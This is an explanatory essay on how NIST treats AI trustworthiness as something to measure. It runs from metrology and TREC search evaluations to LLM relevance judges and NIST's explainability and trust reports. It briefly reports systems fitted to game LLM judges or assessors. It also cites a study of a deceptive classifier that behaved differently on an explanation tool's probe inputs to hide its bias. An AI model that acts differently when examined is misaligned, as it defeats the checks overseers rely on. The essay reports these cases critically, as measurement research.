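# Measurement as the basis of AI trustworthiness at NIST, and its limits for frontier models

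## What does it mean to treat trustworthiness as something to measure?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement laboratory. It keeps the country's physical measurement standards, and since 2019 it has also led federal work on what makes an artificial intelligence (AI) system trustworthy. Its approach to AI starts from the premise, familiar in physics and engineering, that somebody has to define a property of a system and find a way to measure it before people can rely on that property.

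Chuck Romine, then director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, made an early case for measuring trustworthiness in NIST's *Trustworthy AI*, a 2020 interview. He said companies are very good at bringing new AI products to market but seldom also think about "how to measure characteristics that are going to be important in the future". He meant privacy, security and resilience. A trustworthy system, in his sense, has such characteristics, so people can adopt it without fear. Elham Tabassi, another senior NIST official, more bluntly told a panel that any approach to trustworthiness "should also provide metrology for how to measure trustworthiness", according to Nextgov's *Creating Responsible AI Presents 'Major Technical Challenges,' NIST Official Says* (2023). Metrology is the science of measurement.

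The fullest early statement is NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan for the federal government's part in writing technical standards for AI. In it, NIST acknowledged that the ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems was limited, and expected standards, metrics and test methods to help. NIST also reprinted an argument from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, about decision-making processes that the law may require to be transparent, such as those in a court. The Center argued that without a standard "defining what algorithmic transparency actually is and how to measure it", nobody can judge objectively whether an AI system complies, or whether it does better than a competing system.

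If that is right, nobody can test a property that has no definition, because there is no way to tell which results count. And a property with no test cannot enter the kind of standard NIST wants. NIST said in the plan that it prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. A performance-based requirement fixes the result and leaves the method to the manufacturer, so someone has to check the result. An auditor can check compliance with a prescriptive rule, such as an obligation to keep records of the training data, just by reading the records. The premise is therefore partly a choice about what standards should look like, and someone satisfied with rules about process could accept less of it.

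Judged this way, trustworthiness was less developed in 2019 than other areas of AI standards. NIST sorted the standards into nine areas and found that eight, including safety and risk management, had some published standards and others in development. Trustworthiness had only standards in development. NIST described work on explainability and security as formative, and was unsure whether there was yet enough scientific and technical basis to write provisions on ethics. It also warned that standards written too early can hold back a technology, while those written too late may not displace what dominant firms have already built.

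### Why a measurement laboratory leads this work

NIST dates from a 1901 act of Congress. It is part of the Department of Commerce and issues voluntary guidance but does not regulate. Tabassi's testimony to Congress, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, described an institution with five Nobel Prize winners and programmes in fields such as semiconductors and cybersecurity. Metrologists would call NIST a national metrology institute, the one body in each country that maintains the national measurement standards to which everyone else can trace their own measurements. Its British counterpart, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), takes a similar approach to AI, though it concedes that most such institutes lack the expertise to study a system's social effects.

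AI became part of NIST's job on 11 February 2019, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which directed NIST to write the standards plan. The motive was commercial as well as protective. NIST (2019) quoted its then director, Walter Copan, as saying that a key to the adoption of AI technologies is that they "be seen as trustworthy". A system can seem trustworthy without being so. The case for measurement is that it bases the appearance of trustworthiness on evidence, since a buyer can look at a test result instead of relying on the seller's word.

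Congress then wrote the task into law through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, enacted on 1 January 2021. The Act allows NIST to support measurement research for trustworthy AI. It also gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework with "common definitions and characterizations for aspects of trustworthiness". The framework must not require anyone to use particular technology products. Congress authorised $64 million for this work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, although an authorisation permits later spending without providing the money.

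Romine told NIST's interviewer that people often asked how an agency with a budget of $150 million could influence a multitrillion-dollar industry. He answered that NIST works in partnership with companies and could never do it alone. A definition that NIST offers as voluntary guidance may also become a condition of sale, because federal agencies write voluntary standards into regulations and cite them when they buy equipment, as NIST pointed out in the 2019 plan.

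The order to produce common definitions made sense because the existing lists of what trustworthiness covers did not match. The 2019 plan listed accuracy, explainability and objectivity among the subjects of trustworthiness standards, and dealt with privacy separately. Romine put privacy near the top of his list. Congress named a dozen aspects, including fairness and ethics, which were not on the plan's list. In March 2021 NIST sponsored a workshop on the subject. According to the National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), the organising committee had to clarify the concept by exploring its attributes, without being given a definition to start from. NIST eventually settled on seven characteristics in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023.

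NIST's assignment has continued through changes of government. A NIST list of its mandates marks an order on generative AI and related subjects as rescinded on 20 January 2025, but the statute remained. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan charged NIST with leading "the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", as quoted in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman), written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests leading models. Recently edited NIST pages say "super intelligence", or SI (also the abbreviation for the International System of Units), instead of AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to change the wording but kept the existing legal definition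 of AI.

### A kilogram weight and a hiring model

Suppose a laboratory wants to know the mass of a steel weight marked "1 kg". The technicians first define the measurand, the exact quantity they mean to determine. JCGM's *2.3 measurand*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, gives the example of a steel rod whose length at 23 °C differs from its length at 20 °C. If the measurand is the length at 20 °C, a measurement taken at 23 °C needs a correction. Finding the mass of the steel weight similarly requires a correction for buoyancy, because the weight displaces about 150 milligrams of air and presses on the balance that much less.

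Next, the technicians compare the weight with a reference weight of known mass, which somebody has compared with a better one, and so on up to the definition of the kilogram. They also repeat the weighing. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, write out the logic of repeated measurement for a person's height, and for mass it becomes

$$\hat{m}_n = m + \epsilon_n$$

where $m$ is the true mass, $\hat{m}_n$ the $n$th reading and $\epsilon_n$ the error in that reading. If the errors are independent and scatter around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $N$ readings closes in on $m$, and its own standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. With $\sigma$ at 10 milligrams, a hundred readings bring the figure down to 1 milligram. The degree to which repeated readings agree is their reliability.

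Reliable measurements can still be wrong. A balance may read 5 milligrams heavy every time, which is one reason to have the reference weight. Averaging doesn't help either when the error depends on what is being measured. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating sites in which men overstated their height more often than women did, and by more, so averaging more profiles would not give a better estimate of the true difference in height between the sexes. After dealing with such errors as best they can, technicians report a value with its measurement uncertainty, a range within which they believe the true value lies.

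The fairness of a model that selects job applicants is a construct, a concept that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B are qualified. A model that picks exactly the qualified applicants selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B. If fairness means that qualified people have the same chance whichever group they belong to, this model is fair. If fairness means equal selection rates, it is far from fair. An engineer could equalize the rates by adjusting the model to take 50 people from each group, but it would then reject ten qualified people in group A and accept ten unqualified people in group B. Both kinds of fairness are measured exactly in this example, yet each model is fair under only one of the definitions.

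Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested": it has several meanings, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. They argue that much of the debate over fairness formulas is really about values, and that putting it in mathematical form makes it harder for the people affected by the systems to follow. The comparison with the kilogram fails here because two measures of fairness may disagree and both be correct about different things. When two balances disagree about a weight, at least one is off and the reference weight will show which, but there is no reference hiring model, certified as fair, to check fairness measures against.

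An IMEKO overview of the field's terms (IMEKO is an international confederation of measurement societies) defines the true value as the value "consistent with the definition of a quantity", and the error as the measured value minus a reference value. A true value therefore requires an agreed definition, and an error can't be calculated without a reference. The glossary of NPL India, that country's national physical laboratory, also lists "definitional uncertainty", the part of the uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the measurand. For a steel weight it is tiny. For fairness it is probably much larger than any other source of uncertainty, and a range probably couldn't express it, since the rival definitions do not scatter around a common value. A statistician who treats the 200 applicants as a sample can say that the gap in selection rates under the original model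 is 20 percentage points, give or take about 14, but that range describes uncertainty about the size of the gap and leaves open whether the gap is unfair.

An employer also can't directly measure whether an applicant is "qualified", and would have to rely on something like managers' ratings of past recruits, which may carry the bias that the test should catch. Jacobs and Wallach describe a real case of this problem in COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in the US justice system for their risk of reoffending. It counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but arrests depend on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does. Even directly observable quantities such as income can be mismeasured. In an example Jacobs and Wallach take from Human Rights Watch, Britain's Universal Credit benefits system could count two monthly wages of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April,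 as one month's income of £2,000 and cut the claimant's benefit accordingly.

Some of the laboratory's routine does carry over to the hiring model. A tester can run it again on the same applicants and see whether the selection rates hold. This is test-retest reliability, one of the ideas that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of language models as judges, takes from Jacobs and Wallach. The harder matter is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. The paper lists several ways to probe it:

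- Content validity: the measure covers every relevant aspect of the concept.
- Convergent validity: its results agree with other measures of the same concept.
- Discriminant validity: the pattern of results shows whether the measure is picking up some other concept.
- Predictive validity: its results predict related things that people can observe.
- Hypothesis validity: its results support what people already know about the concept.

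Judgements based on these checks are a matter of degree and can change with the setting. In the hiring example, the two measures fail the convergent check, but the failure doesn't show which one to drop.

Physical measurement involves such choices too. Jacobs and Wallach point out that someone measuring height has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is the right quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair. They think people should keep measuring constructs, but should write down their assumptions and test them so that others can see where they disagree. The best argument for NIST's approach to a property like fairness may be that even a failed attempt to define it brings the disagreement into the open.

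### Models with no fixed task

Unlike a hiring model, a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time) has no fixed task. The same model may debug a program for one user and answer a medical question for another. Even deciding whether a model is a frontier model requires measurement. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, US agencies are to develop a secret benchmark (a set of test items with a scoring rule) that the National Security Agency will use to decide which new models qualify.

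The early definitions of trustworthiness more or less assumed that a system had a particular task. Romine explained resilience to NIST's interviewer as the ability to fail gracefully outside "the boundaries of its nominal operating environment". A tester can apply that definition to a system that drives cars on motorways, because a gravel track is plainly outside the boundary. The boundary is much less clear for a frontier model. The legal definition of AI, which Giella quotes, has a similar gap. It refers to systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", but the users of a frontier model supply many of those objectives after the developer has tested and released it.

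NIST had met a milder form of the problem by 2019. In the plan, it described its own tests of search engines and emergency-response robots as successes, but added that such efforts "are limited by being domain-specific". It proposed more metrics and testbeds across more domains. That could work for a set of specialised systems. But a model that accepts any request in ordinary language has no fixed list of tasks, so its testers have to pick some and argue that the results hold for the rest.

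NIST has not yet settled whether that argument succeeds. Keller and colleagues write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurement is valid. Their example is a claim about a model's mathematical reasoning based on a benchmark that recorded only how often the model answered maths problems correctly. Their open research questions include how well measures of general problem-solving predict performance on specific tasks, and how well tests before release predict what a system does afterwards.

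## What did NIST learn from testing search engines and speech recognisers?

The search-engine tests that NIST counted as a success in its 2019 plan are common-task evaluations: many teams work on the same task and data, and a neutral body scores them all with the same metric. NIST took up the method in the second half of the 1980s. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, was paying several laboratories to build speech recognisers and needed a way to compare them. In an early task, the systems had to transcribe spoken questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Each laboratory ran its system on the same new recordings and sent back the transcripts. NIST compared these with a transcript made by people, which served as the ground truth (the answers that testers accept as correct), and computed the word error rate

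$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of words in the human transcript and $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the words that the system got wrong, left out and added. If the speaker says "show me the ships in port" and the system returns "show the chips in port now", there is one error of each kind in six words, so the rate is 50%.

Two people who listen to a clear recording will write down nearly the same words, so there was little dispute about the correct transcript. But recognisers that did well on newspaper articles read aloud did much worse on telephone conversations, so a word error rate meant little unless one knew which test it came from. Search was harder to score because people often disagree about whether a document answers a question.

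### A round of TREC

NIST's tests of search systems, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), also began with DARPA money. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, write that the field had lacked large document collections to search and a standard way to compare results. Donna Harman of NIST had built a large collection for DARPA and persuaded the agency to share it. The first TREC, in 1992, had about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest collection in common use until then.

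TREC follows the Cranfield approach, named after experiments that Cyril Cleverdon ran at Cranfield, England, in the 1960s. Its test collections consist of documents, topics (statements of what somebody wants to know) and judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. Ian Soboroff of NIST lists the approach's simplifying assumptions in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). They are that a document is relevant if it is about the topic, regardless of what the user has already read, that one set of judgements represents all users, and that every document has been judged for every topic.

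Harman's *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)* describes how this worked in 1995. The assessors, who would later judge the documents, brought in questions they wanted answered. NIST chose 50 from about 150, dropping any that seemed ambiguous or matched too many documents. One was about the Quebec separatists' chances of winning independence. In the main task that used these new questions, the participating groups, which included Xerox and Cornell University, searched a collection of about 570,000 documents, among them news stories, patents and US government notices. For each question, they sent NIST their systems' top 1,000 documents in ranked order.

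The assessors would have had to make about 28 million decisions to judge every document on every topic. NIST used pooling instead. For each topic, it took the top 100 documents from each submitted ranking, merged them and removed the duplicates, which left an average of 1,711 documents. The person who had written the topic then read the pool and found, on average, 130 relevant documents. NIST treated everything outside the pool as irrelevant. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* (IR is information retrieval), Voorhees shows the pool sorted by document number, which gives assessors no hint of how the systems ranked the documents.

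NIST then scored the rankings, and the groups met at a workshop in November to compare methods. NIST describes the research as precompetitive, with results shared openly. Participants also discussed where their systems had failed, which Rowe and colleagues call uncommon even among academics. NIST has used the same basic format for face recognition and more recently for generative models in its GenAI and AITE programmes.

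### What a missing document does to a score

The guide *Common Evaluation Measures* defines precision as the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall as the share of all relevant items that the system retrieved. Average precision combines the two for a ranked list:

$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k} P(k)\,\mathrm{rel}(k)$$

Here $R$ is the number of relevant documents known for the topic, $P(k)$ is the precision of the first $k$ results, and $\mathrm{rel}(k)$ is 1 if the document at rank $k$ is relevant and 0 if not. Suppose a topic has three known relevant documents and system A puts them at ranks 1, 3 and 5. A's score is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3, or about 0.76. Now suppose a fourth relevant document exists that no pooled system found. Counting it leaves the sum the same but raises the divisor to 4, so A's score falls to about 0.57 although its ranking has not changed.

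The table adds system B, which also missed the fourth document, and system C, which was built after the pool closed and finds that document.

| System | Ranks of the three known documents | Rank of the fourth | Score with three known | Score with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 | not found | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| B | 2, 4, 6 | not found | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| C | 1, 4, 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Systems A and B each lose a quarter of their score, so A stays ahead of B. System C is the best of the three, but the incomplete judgements put it behind A. Relevant documents missing from the judgements are therefore mostly harmless when every system failed to find them, but they distort the ranking when a new system is good at finding them.

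To check how many relevant documents it was missing, NIST had assessors read the second hundred documents from some or all of the systems after TREC-2 and TREC-3. They found a median of 21 new relevant documents per topic after TREC-2, an increase of 11%, and 30 after TREC-3. Harman considered this acceptable, though NIST also made the topics narrower, and the average number of relevant documents fell from 277 in TREC-1 to 130 in TREC-4. Voorhees's slides cite a 1998 study by Justin Zobel, which found that the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems and that the collections were not biased against systems outside the pool.

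This has become harder to guarantee as collections have grown. Slides from CLEF, a European counterpart of TREC, explain that in a very large collection, a pool of fixed depth can fill up with documents that merely contain the topic's words. The slides also describe a test of whether a collection is fair to newcomers, in which researchers delete the relevant documents that only one team found, rescore every team, and see how far that team drops. NIST now discourages researchers from using one 2021 TREC collection because it grew too large for its pools.

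### Assessors disagree, but the order mostly holds

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether differences of opinion about relevance undermine TREC's comparison of systems. In an experiment that NIST summarises, two additional assessors independently rejudged documents for each TREC-4 topic, and 14 assessors took part altogether. For each topic, the additional assessors read up to 200 documents that the first assessor had called relevant and 200 that the first assessor had rejected. Voorhees then had three sets of judgments for each of 48 topics and could make an answer key by choosing one set per topic, which gave $3^{48}$ possible keys. Voorhees scored the TREC-4 systems with a sample of these keys and compared the resulting rankings.

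The assessors disagreed a lot. The usual measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. The two additional assessors had overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 with the first. According to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), these figures overstate agreement because the sample included most of the documents first judged relevant but few of the rest. Estimates for the whole pool are 0.30 and 0.35.

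Harman had reported 88% agreement between the first assessor and either of the others. Simple agreement can be much higher than overlap because it also counts the documents that both assessors reject. If two assessors each pick 10 relevant documents out of 100 and have 6 in common, they agree on 92 of the 100, but their overlap is only 6 of the 14 documents that at least one of them picked, or 0.43.

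Voorhees compared the orders using Kendall's tau, which equals $1 - 2s$, where $s$ is the share of pairs of systems that swap places. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. NIST gives the mean tau between orders from different answer keys as 0.938, so only about 3% of pairs swapped. Results were similar for other sets of topics, metrics and kinds of assessor. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the work and lists a lower tau of 0.890, which still means that fewer than 6% of pairs swapped.

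The likely reason is that a strict assessor lowers every system's score on a topic, and that quirks which favour one system tend to cancel out over dozens of topics. The scores themselves did vary with the assessor, and they varied even more with the topics. NIST cut the average topic from 119 words in TREC-3 to 16 in TREC-4. City University in London used similar algorithms in both years, and its score dropped by 36%. Cornell's new system was a major improvement on its old one but scored 14% lower. Voorhees therefore considers it invalid to compare scores from two TREC collections directly. To measure progress, researchers have to run old and new systems on the same collection. Cornell's Chris Buckley and two colleagues did this with the 1992 collection and found that most systems had improved significantly by 1997.

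This limits what such a test can contribute to trustworthiness. A buyer can use TREC results to judge which of two search engines is probably better, but not whether either is good enough, because an average precision of 0.3 might reflect a poor system, hard topics or a strict assessor.

Some kinds of error in the answer key can also change the order of the systems. In 2001 Soboroff and two colleagues labelled random documents from the pools as relevant, and the best systems ranked among the worst. Other researchers later explained that picking at random from the pool favoured documents that many systems had retrieved, so systems scored well for returning popular documents, while the best systems stand out by finding what others miss. Voorhees's result is reassuring about differences of opinion between careful readers, but it doesn't extend to a systematic bias that favours some systems over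 others.

### What TREC was worth

NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate TREC's economic value. Rowe and colleagues at RTI estimated that running TREC from 1991 to 2009 cost $29 million in 2009 dollars, and that users spent about $1 million more to take part or adopt its materials. They put the benefits at $105 million, or $153 million when they extrapolated to organisations outside their survey. After discounting at 7% a year, they found that each dollar spent had returned between $3.35 and $5.07.

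These figures depend on a survey in which the researchers asked 404 people, 93 of them in the United States, what TREC was worth to them. Nearly all the US respondents had used TREC's collections, so they knew the subject but had some reason to overstate its value. The ratio excludes benefits to the public. Respondents guessed that web users in 2009 could find what they wanted in about half the time it took in 1999, and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. From these answers, the researchers calculated that TREC had saved US users as many as 3.15 billion hours, an estimate much less certain than the cost-benefit ratio. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told the researchers that TREC had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, when its collections failed to keep up with the size of the web.

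Even if the true return was half as large, TREC was cheap for what it did. Most of its value came from shared data and fair comparisons, which no single company had much reason to pay for.

### The conditions behind the method

Common-task evaluation worked for speech and search because several things were true at once:

- Every team did the same well-defined task.
- People agreed on the right answers, or closely enough.
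- The systems had not seen the test data.
- The scorer had no stake in the result.
- The systems behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing them.

The early speech tests met these conditions fairly well, but TREC had to relax some of them. It began with two main tasks, searching a fixed collection on new topics and searching new documents on known topics. TREC-4 added separate tracks for Spanish documents, text with deliberate errors and interactive searching, among others. By 2000 TREC consisted entirely of tracks. Most could reuse the basic procedure, but the interactive track was awkward because the searcher's skill affected the results. Harman wrote that few tools existed for evaluating interactive systems and that none seemed appropriate to TREC.

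TREC never had full agreement on the right answers. It used one assessor's opinion for each topic instead, and Voorhees's experiments justify this, at least for comparing systems.

The data were only partly unseen, since the groups in each main task already knew either the documents or the topics. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes a closed environment that the organisers developed so that systems could run on sensitive data without participants seeing it. But a normal TREC collection becomes public after its round, and researchers may then use it for years. Parry and colleagues studied the effect of this on a popular 2019 collection by assigning two new assessors, from a group of eight academics, to each topic. Overlap was only 0.15, perhaps partly because the topics were bare queries and the assessors chose among four grades of relevance.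 The order of systems again held up well, with a tau of 0.897, but some models dropped sharply under the new judgements, which suggests that their developers had fitted them to the original assessors' opinions.

Parry and colleagues also scored their human assessors as if they were search systems. On a metric that rewards placing the most relevant documents first, a person scored about 0.81 out of 1, and the best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. Parry and colleagues conclude that test collections can expire. A further gain on this one might mean only that a system had become better at guessing what particular assessors thought in 2019.

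NIST remained a neutral scorer throughout, though it drew its pools of documents for judging from the participants' submissions. It did not have to prevent systems from behaving differently under test, because an ordinary search engine cannot tell a TREC topic from any other query. The developers can still adjust a search engine to suit a test, and the risk grows when they can run the scorer themselves.

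### Can a language model replace the assessors?

Relevance judgements are expensive. Soboroff says a typical track needs six contractors for two to four weeks. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), by Guglielmo Faggioli and colleagues, sets out the arguments for and against giving the work to a large language model (LLM), and a compromise between them. When they had GPT-3.5 rejudge the systems from a 2021 TREC track, the resulting ranking had a tau of 0.86 with the human ranking. They still advised against dropping human assessors, because search engines serve people and because LLMs would end up grading the output of other LLMs.

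In November 2024 Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They used UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of the LLM assessor behind Microsoft's Bing, to judge 75 entries in a 2024 TREC track. The resulting ranking matched the human one with a tau of 0.89, about as close as two sets of human judgements get, and they concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judgements. Soboroff was a co-author, though he had published *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* two months earlier.

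In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the same data, focusing on the highest-ranked systems. Among the best 20, tau was only 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs changed order. Part of this may be noise, since people had judged only 27 of the 301 queries. Human assessors would probably also disagree more about systems that are close together, but Clarke and Dietz give no figure for that. Still, researchers who claim a new best system need these comparisons to be right.

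Their stronger evidence is about gaming. Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had entered a system that used an LLM's relevance judgements to produce its final ranking. It came fifth on UMBRELA's judgements and 28th on human ones. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team re-ranked its results with UMBRELA. The systems improved according to human judges, so developers would have a good reason to do this. But UMBRELA's scores no longer separated the systems reliably. It gave twelve of them near-perfect scores above 0.95, while human judgements gave them 0.68 to 0.72, and its ranking of the top five correlated negatively with the human ranking (tau was −0.40).

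Soboroff's objection is more general. A system gets a perfect score by agreeing with the answer key, so no system can score higher than the key. If an LLM wrote the key, a better LLM will lose marks wherever it corrects the old one's mistakes, as system C does in the table above. Soboroff accepts that human keys impose a ceiling too, and regards many reports of "super-human" benchmark scores as measurement error. His argument proves a bit less than he suggests, because a better system must score below 100% but may still outscore worse systems, depending on how often and where it departs from the key. The practical worry is that the model writing the key is likely to be part of the systems under test, and the Waterloo simulation bears this out.

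Some uses of LLMs avoid the problem. Soboroff would let a model act as a judge when it has information that the competing systems lack, for instance from training on human judgements of the same topics. He also suggests that a model could check an assessor's work for mistakes. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) likewise favours a specialised judge for each topic over a general model with a prompt.

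The dispute was still open in 2026, when the paper *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* examined the tendency of LLM judges to overrate relevance. If a judge overrated every system equally, comparisons between systems could still be valid, as they were at TREC despite strict and lenient assessors. The evidence so far suggests that LLM judges overrate some systems more than others. Research that Clarke and Dietz cite found that LLM judges clearly favoured rankings produced by LLMs, and Soboroff describes a study in which the passages that a model wrongly judged relevant often contained the words of the query.

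## How far did NIST's reports of 2019 to 2022 make trustworthiness measurable?

Word error rate and average precision measure how well a system finds the right answer. Trustworthiness covers more than that. Between October 2019 and March 2022, NIST staff wrote reports on subjects including AI systems' explanations, users' trust in AI, resistance to attack, and bias. They mostly started with definitions and left the measures for later. Of these four subjects, only bias was supported by a large NIST test.

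The National Academies asked, among other questions for the March 2021 workshop, what people already knew about measuring each attribute of trustworthy AI. Some of the outside experts who spoke there thought the difficulty began before measurement, with defining the attributes.

### Explanations for different readers

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what a system must do to count as explainable. They finished the report in September 2021, after NIST had collected public comments on a draft, and described it as a roadmap for later measurement. The four principles are:

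- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced an output, or how the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

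Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. The bank could satisfy the first principle with almost any reason, even "your score was too low", because Phillips and colleagues deliberately set no standard of quality for it. The second principle requires that the applicant can understand the reason, and the third that it is the real one. Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, since the bank can truthfully explain how its model wrongly rejected a good applicant. Under the fourth principle, a system should sometimes decline to answer. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier shown a picture of an apple, or of a bird too blurry to identify.

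The second principle makes measurement hard because the same explanation can be clear to one person and useless to another. The applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, a regulator wants to know whether the bank followed the law, and an engineer wants to know which input misled the model. Phillips and colleagues add that what a person finds meaningful changes with experience and depends on the explanation's purpose. A tornado warning needs only a couple of words because people have to take shelter quickly, but someone debugging a system may want pages of detail.

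The measurand therefore has to be how meaningful an explanation is to a particular audience for a particular purpose. A quantity can depend on conditions and still be measurable. The length of a steel rod changes with temperature, for example, but metrologists can correct for that. Nobody has a correction that converts engineers' scores for an explanation into loan applicants' scores, so a tester would have to repeat the study with loan applicants.

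Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research had made much the same point at the workshop. According to the National Academies, she said interpretability was hard to measure or even define because different people need different things from it. She suggested testing which features of a model help its users achieve their goals.

Phillips and colleagues review several measures of this kind that researchers had already tried. In forward simulation, people see an input and try to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the resulting output, then predict what the model would do if the input changed. If people predict 60% of a model's decisions correctly without an explanation and 75% with one, the explanation raises their accuracy on that task by 15 percentage points. Other researchers measured whether explanations helped people do a job, such as telling genuine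 hotel reviews from fake ones, or asked people to rate the explanations.

An easier option is to measure the model's size or complexity and assume that people understand simple models better, but this can mislead. In one experiment that Phillips and colleagues cite, people could predict a model better when they saw less of how it worked, perhaps because the fuller version gave them too much information.

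People can also understand a false explanation, so an explanation's accuracy must be measured separately. For image classifiers, researchers delete the pixels that an explanation marks as important and measure how far the classifier's score drops. If the explanation is right that a model recognises zebras by their stripes, blanking out the stripes should reduce the score more than blanking out the same number of pixels elsewhere. But the score could also drop because the model was not trained on pictures with missing pixels. Some researchers therefore retrain the model on the altered pictures before testing it, but this tests a different model from the one they wanted to explain.

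Another method is to build a simple model that imitates the complex one and count how often the two agree, treating the complex model's outputs as the ground truth. Suppose a bank's model relies on applicants' postcodes, and an imitation that uses only income reproduces 95 of 100 decisions because income and postcode are correlated. Despite this agreement, the imitation gives the wrong reason for the decisions. Phillips and colleagues cite research that makes this objection, and a study in which researchers built a deliberately deceptive classifier. The classifier gave biased answers on real data but different answers on the slightly altered inputs that a popular explanation tool uses to probe a model, so the tool's explanations hid the bias.

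One way around the problem is to use a model simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short decision tree, which serves as its own explanation. Agus Sudjianto of the bank Wells Fargo argued at the workshop that lenders should do this for critical decisions such as credit approval. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy lenders would lose. Phillips and colleagues report the common view that there is a trade-off and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that often there isn't one.

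For knowledge limits, Phillips and colleagues found little work on evaluation and discussed no measures. A tester could easily count how often a bird classifier rejects pictures of apples. But the tester could not try everything that is not a bird, and a good result with apples may not carry over to drawings of birds or photographs of aeroplanes.

A model may also be confident when it shouldn't be. Katherine Heller of Duke University and Google told the workshop about models that learned to identify serious skin lesions from pictures of patients who had already had surgery. The models relied heavily on the surgical scars, so they had trouble with patients who had not yet had the operation they needed. A rule that makes a model abstain when its confidence is low might not catch these errors, because the model could be confident that a patient without a scar was healthy.

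Phillips and colleagues also asked whether people meet the four principles, and concluded that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. Jurors often misunderstand what forensic scientists tell them. Human performance therefore provides a rather low baseline for comparison.

### An equation for users' trust

Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, took up a different question, which was how much a person trusts a system. They drew on decades of research into trust in machines, including an observation by the researcher Bonnie Muir that some people used automated banking machines and others did not, although the machines were the same. Any difference in trust had to come from the people. Stanton and Jensen therefore wrote the trust of user $u$ in system $s$ in context $a$ as a product of two terms:

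$$T(u,s,a) = UTP(u) \times PST(u,s,a)$$

$UTP$ is "user trust potential", the person's general readiness to trust AI, which may depend on things like personality, age and experience. $PST$ is "perceived system trustworthiness". It is in turn the product of a score for user experience, $UX$, and a score for "perceived technical trustworthiness", $PTT$:

$$PTT = \sum_{c=1}^{9} p_c\, s_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{q_c}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} q_i}, \qquad s_c = \frac{m_c}{r_a}$$

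The sum runs over nine characteristics. The user rates how much each one matters in the context ($q_c$, from 1 to 10), and dividing each rating by their total gives weights $p_c$ that add up to 1. The other factor, $s_c$, represents whether the system is good enough on that characteristic. It is the system's measured value $m_c$ divided by the context's risk $r_a$, which is also rated from 1 to 10.

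In two examples Stanton and Jensen made up, a doctor in a critical care unit uses an AI system for diagnosis, with a risk of 10, and a student uses one that picks music, with a risk of 2. In the table, "reliability" means consistent performance, as it does in engineering.

| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Diagnosis system's value | Student's rating | Music system's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
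| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |

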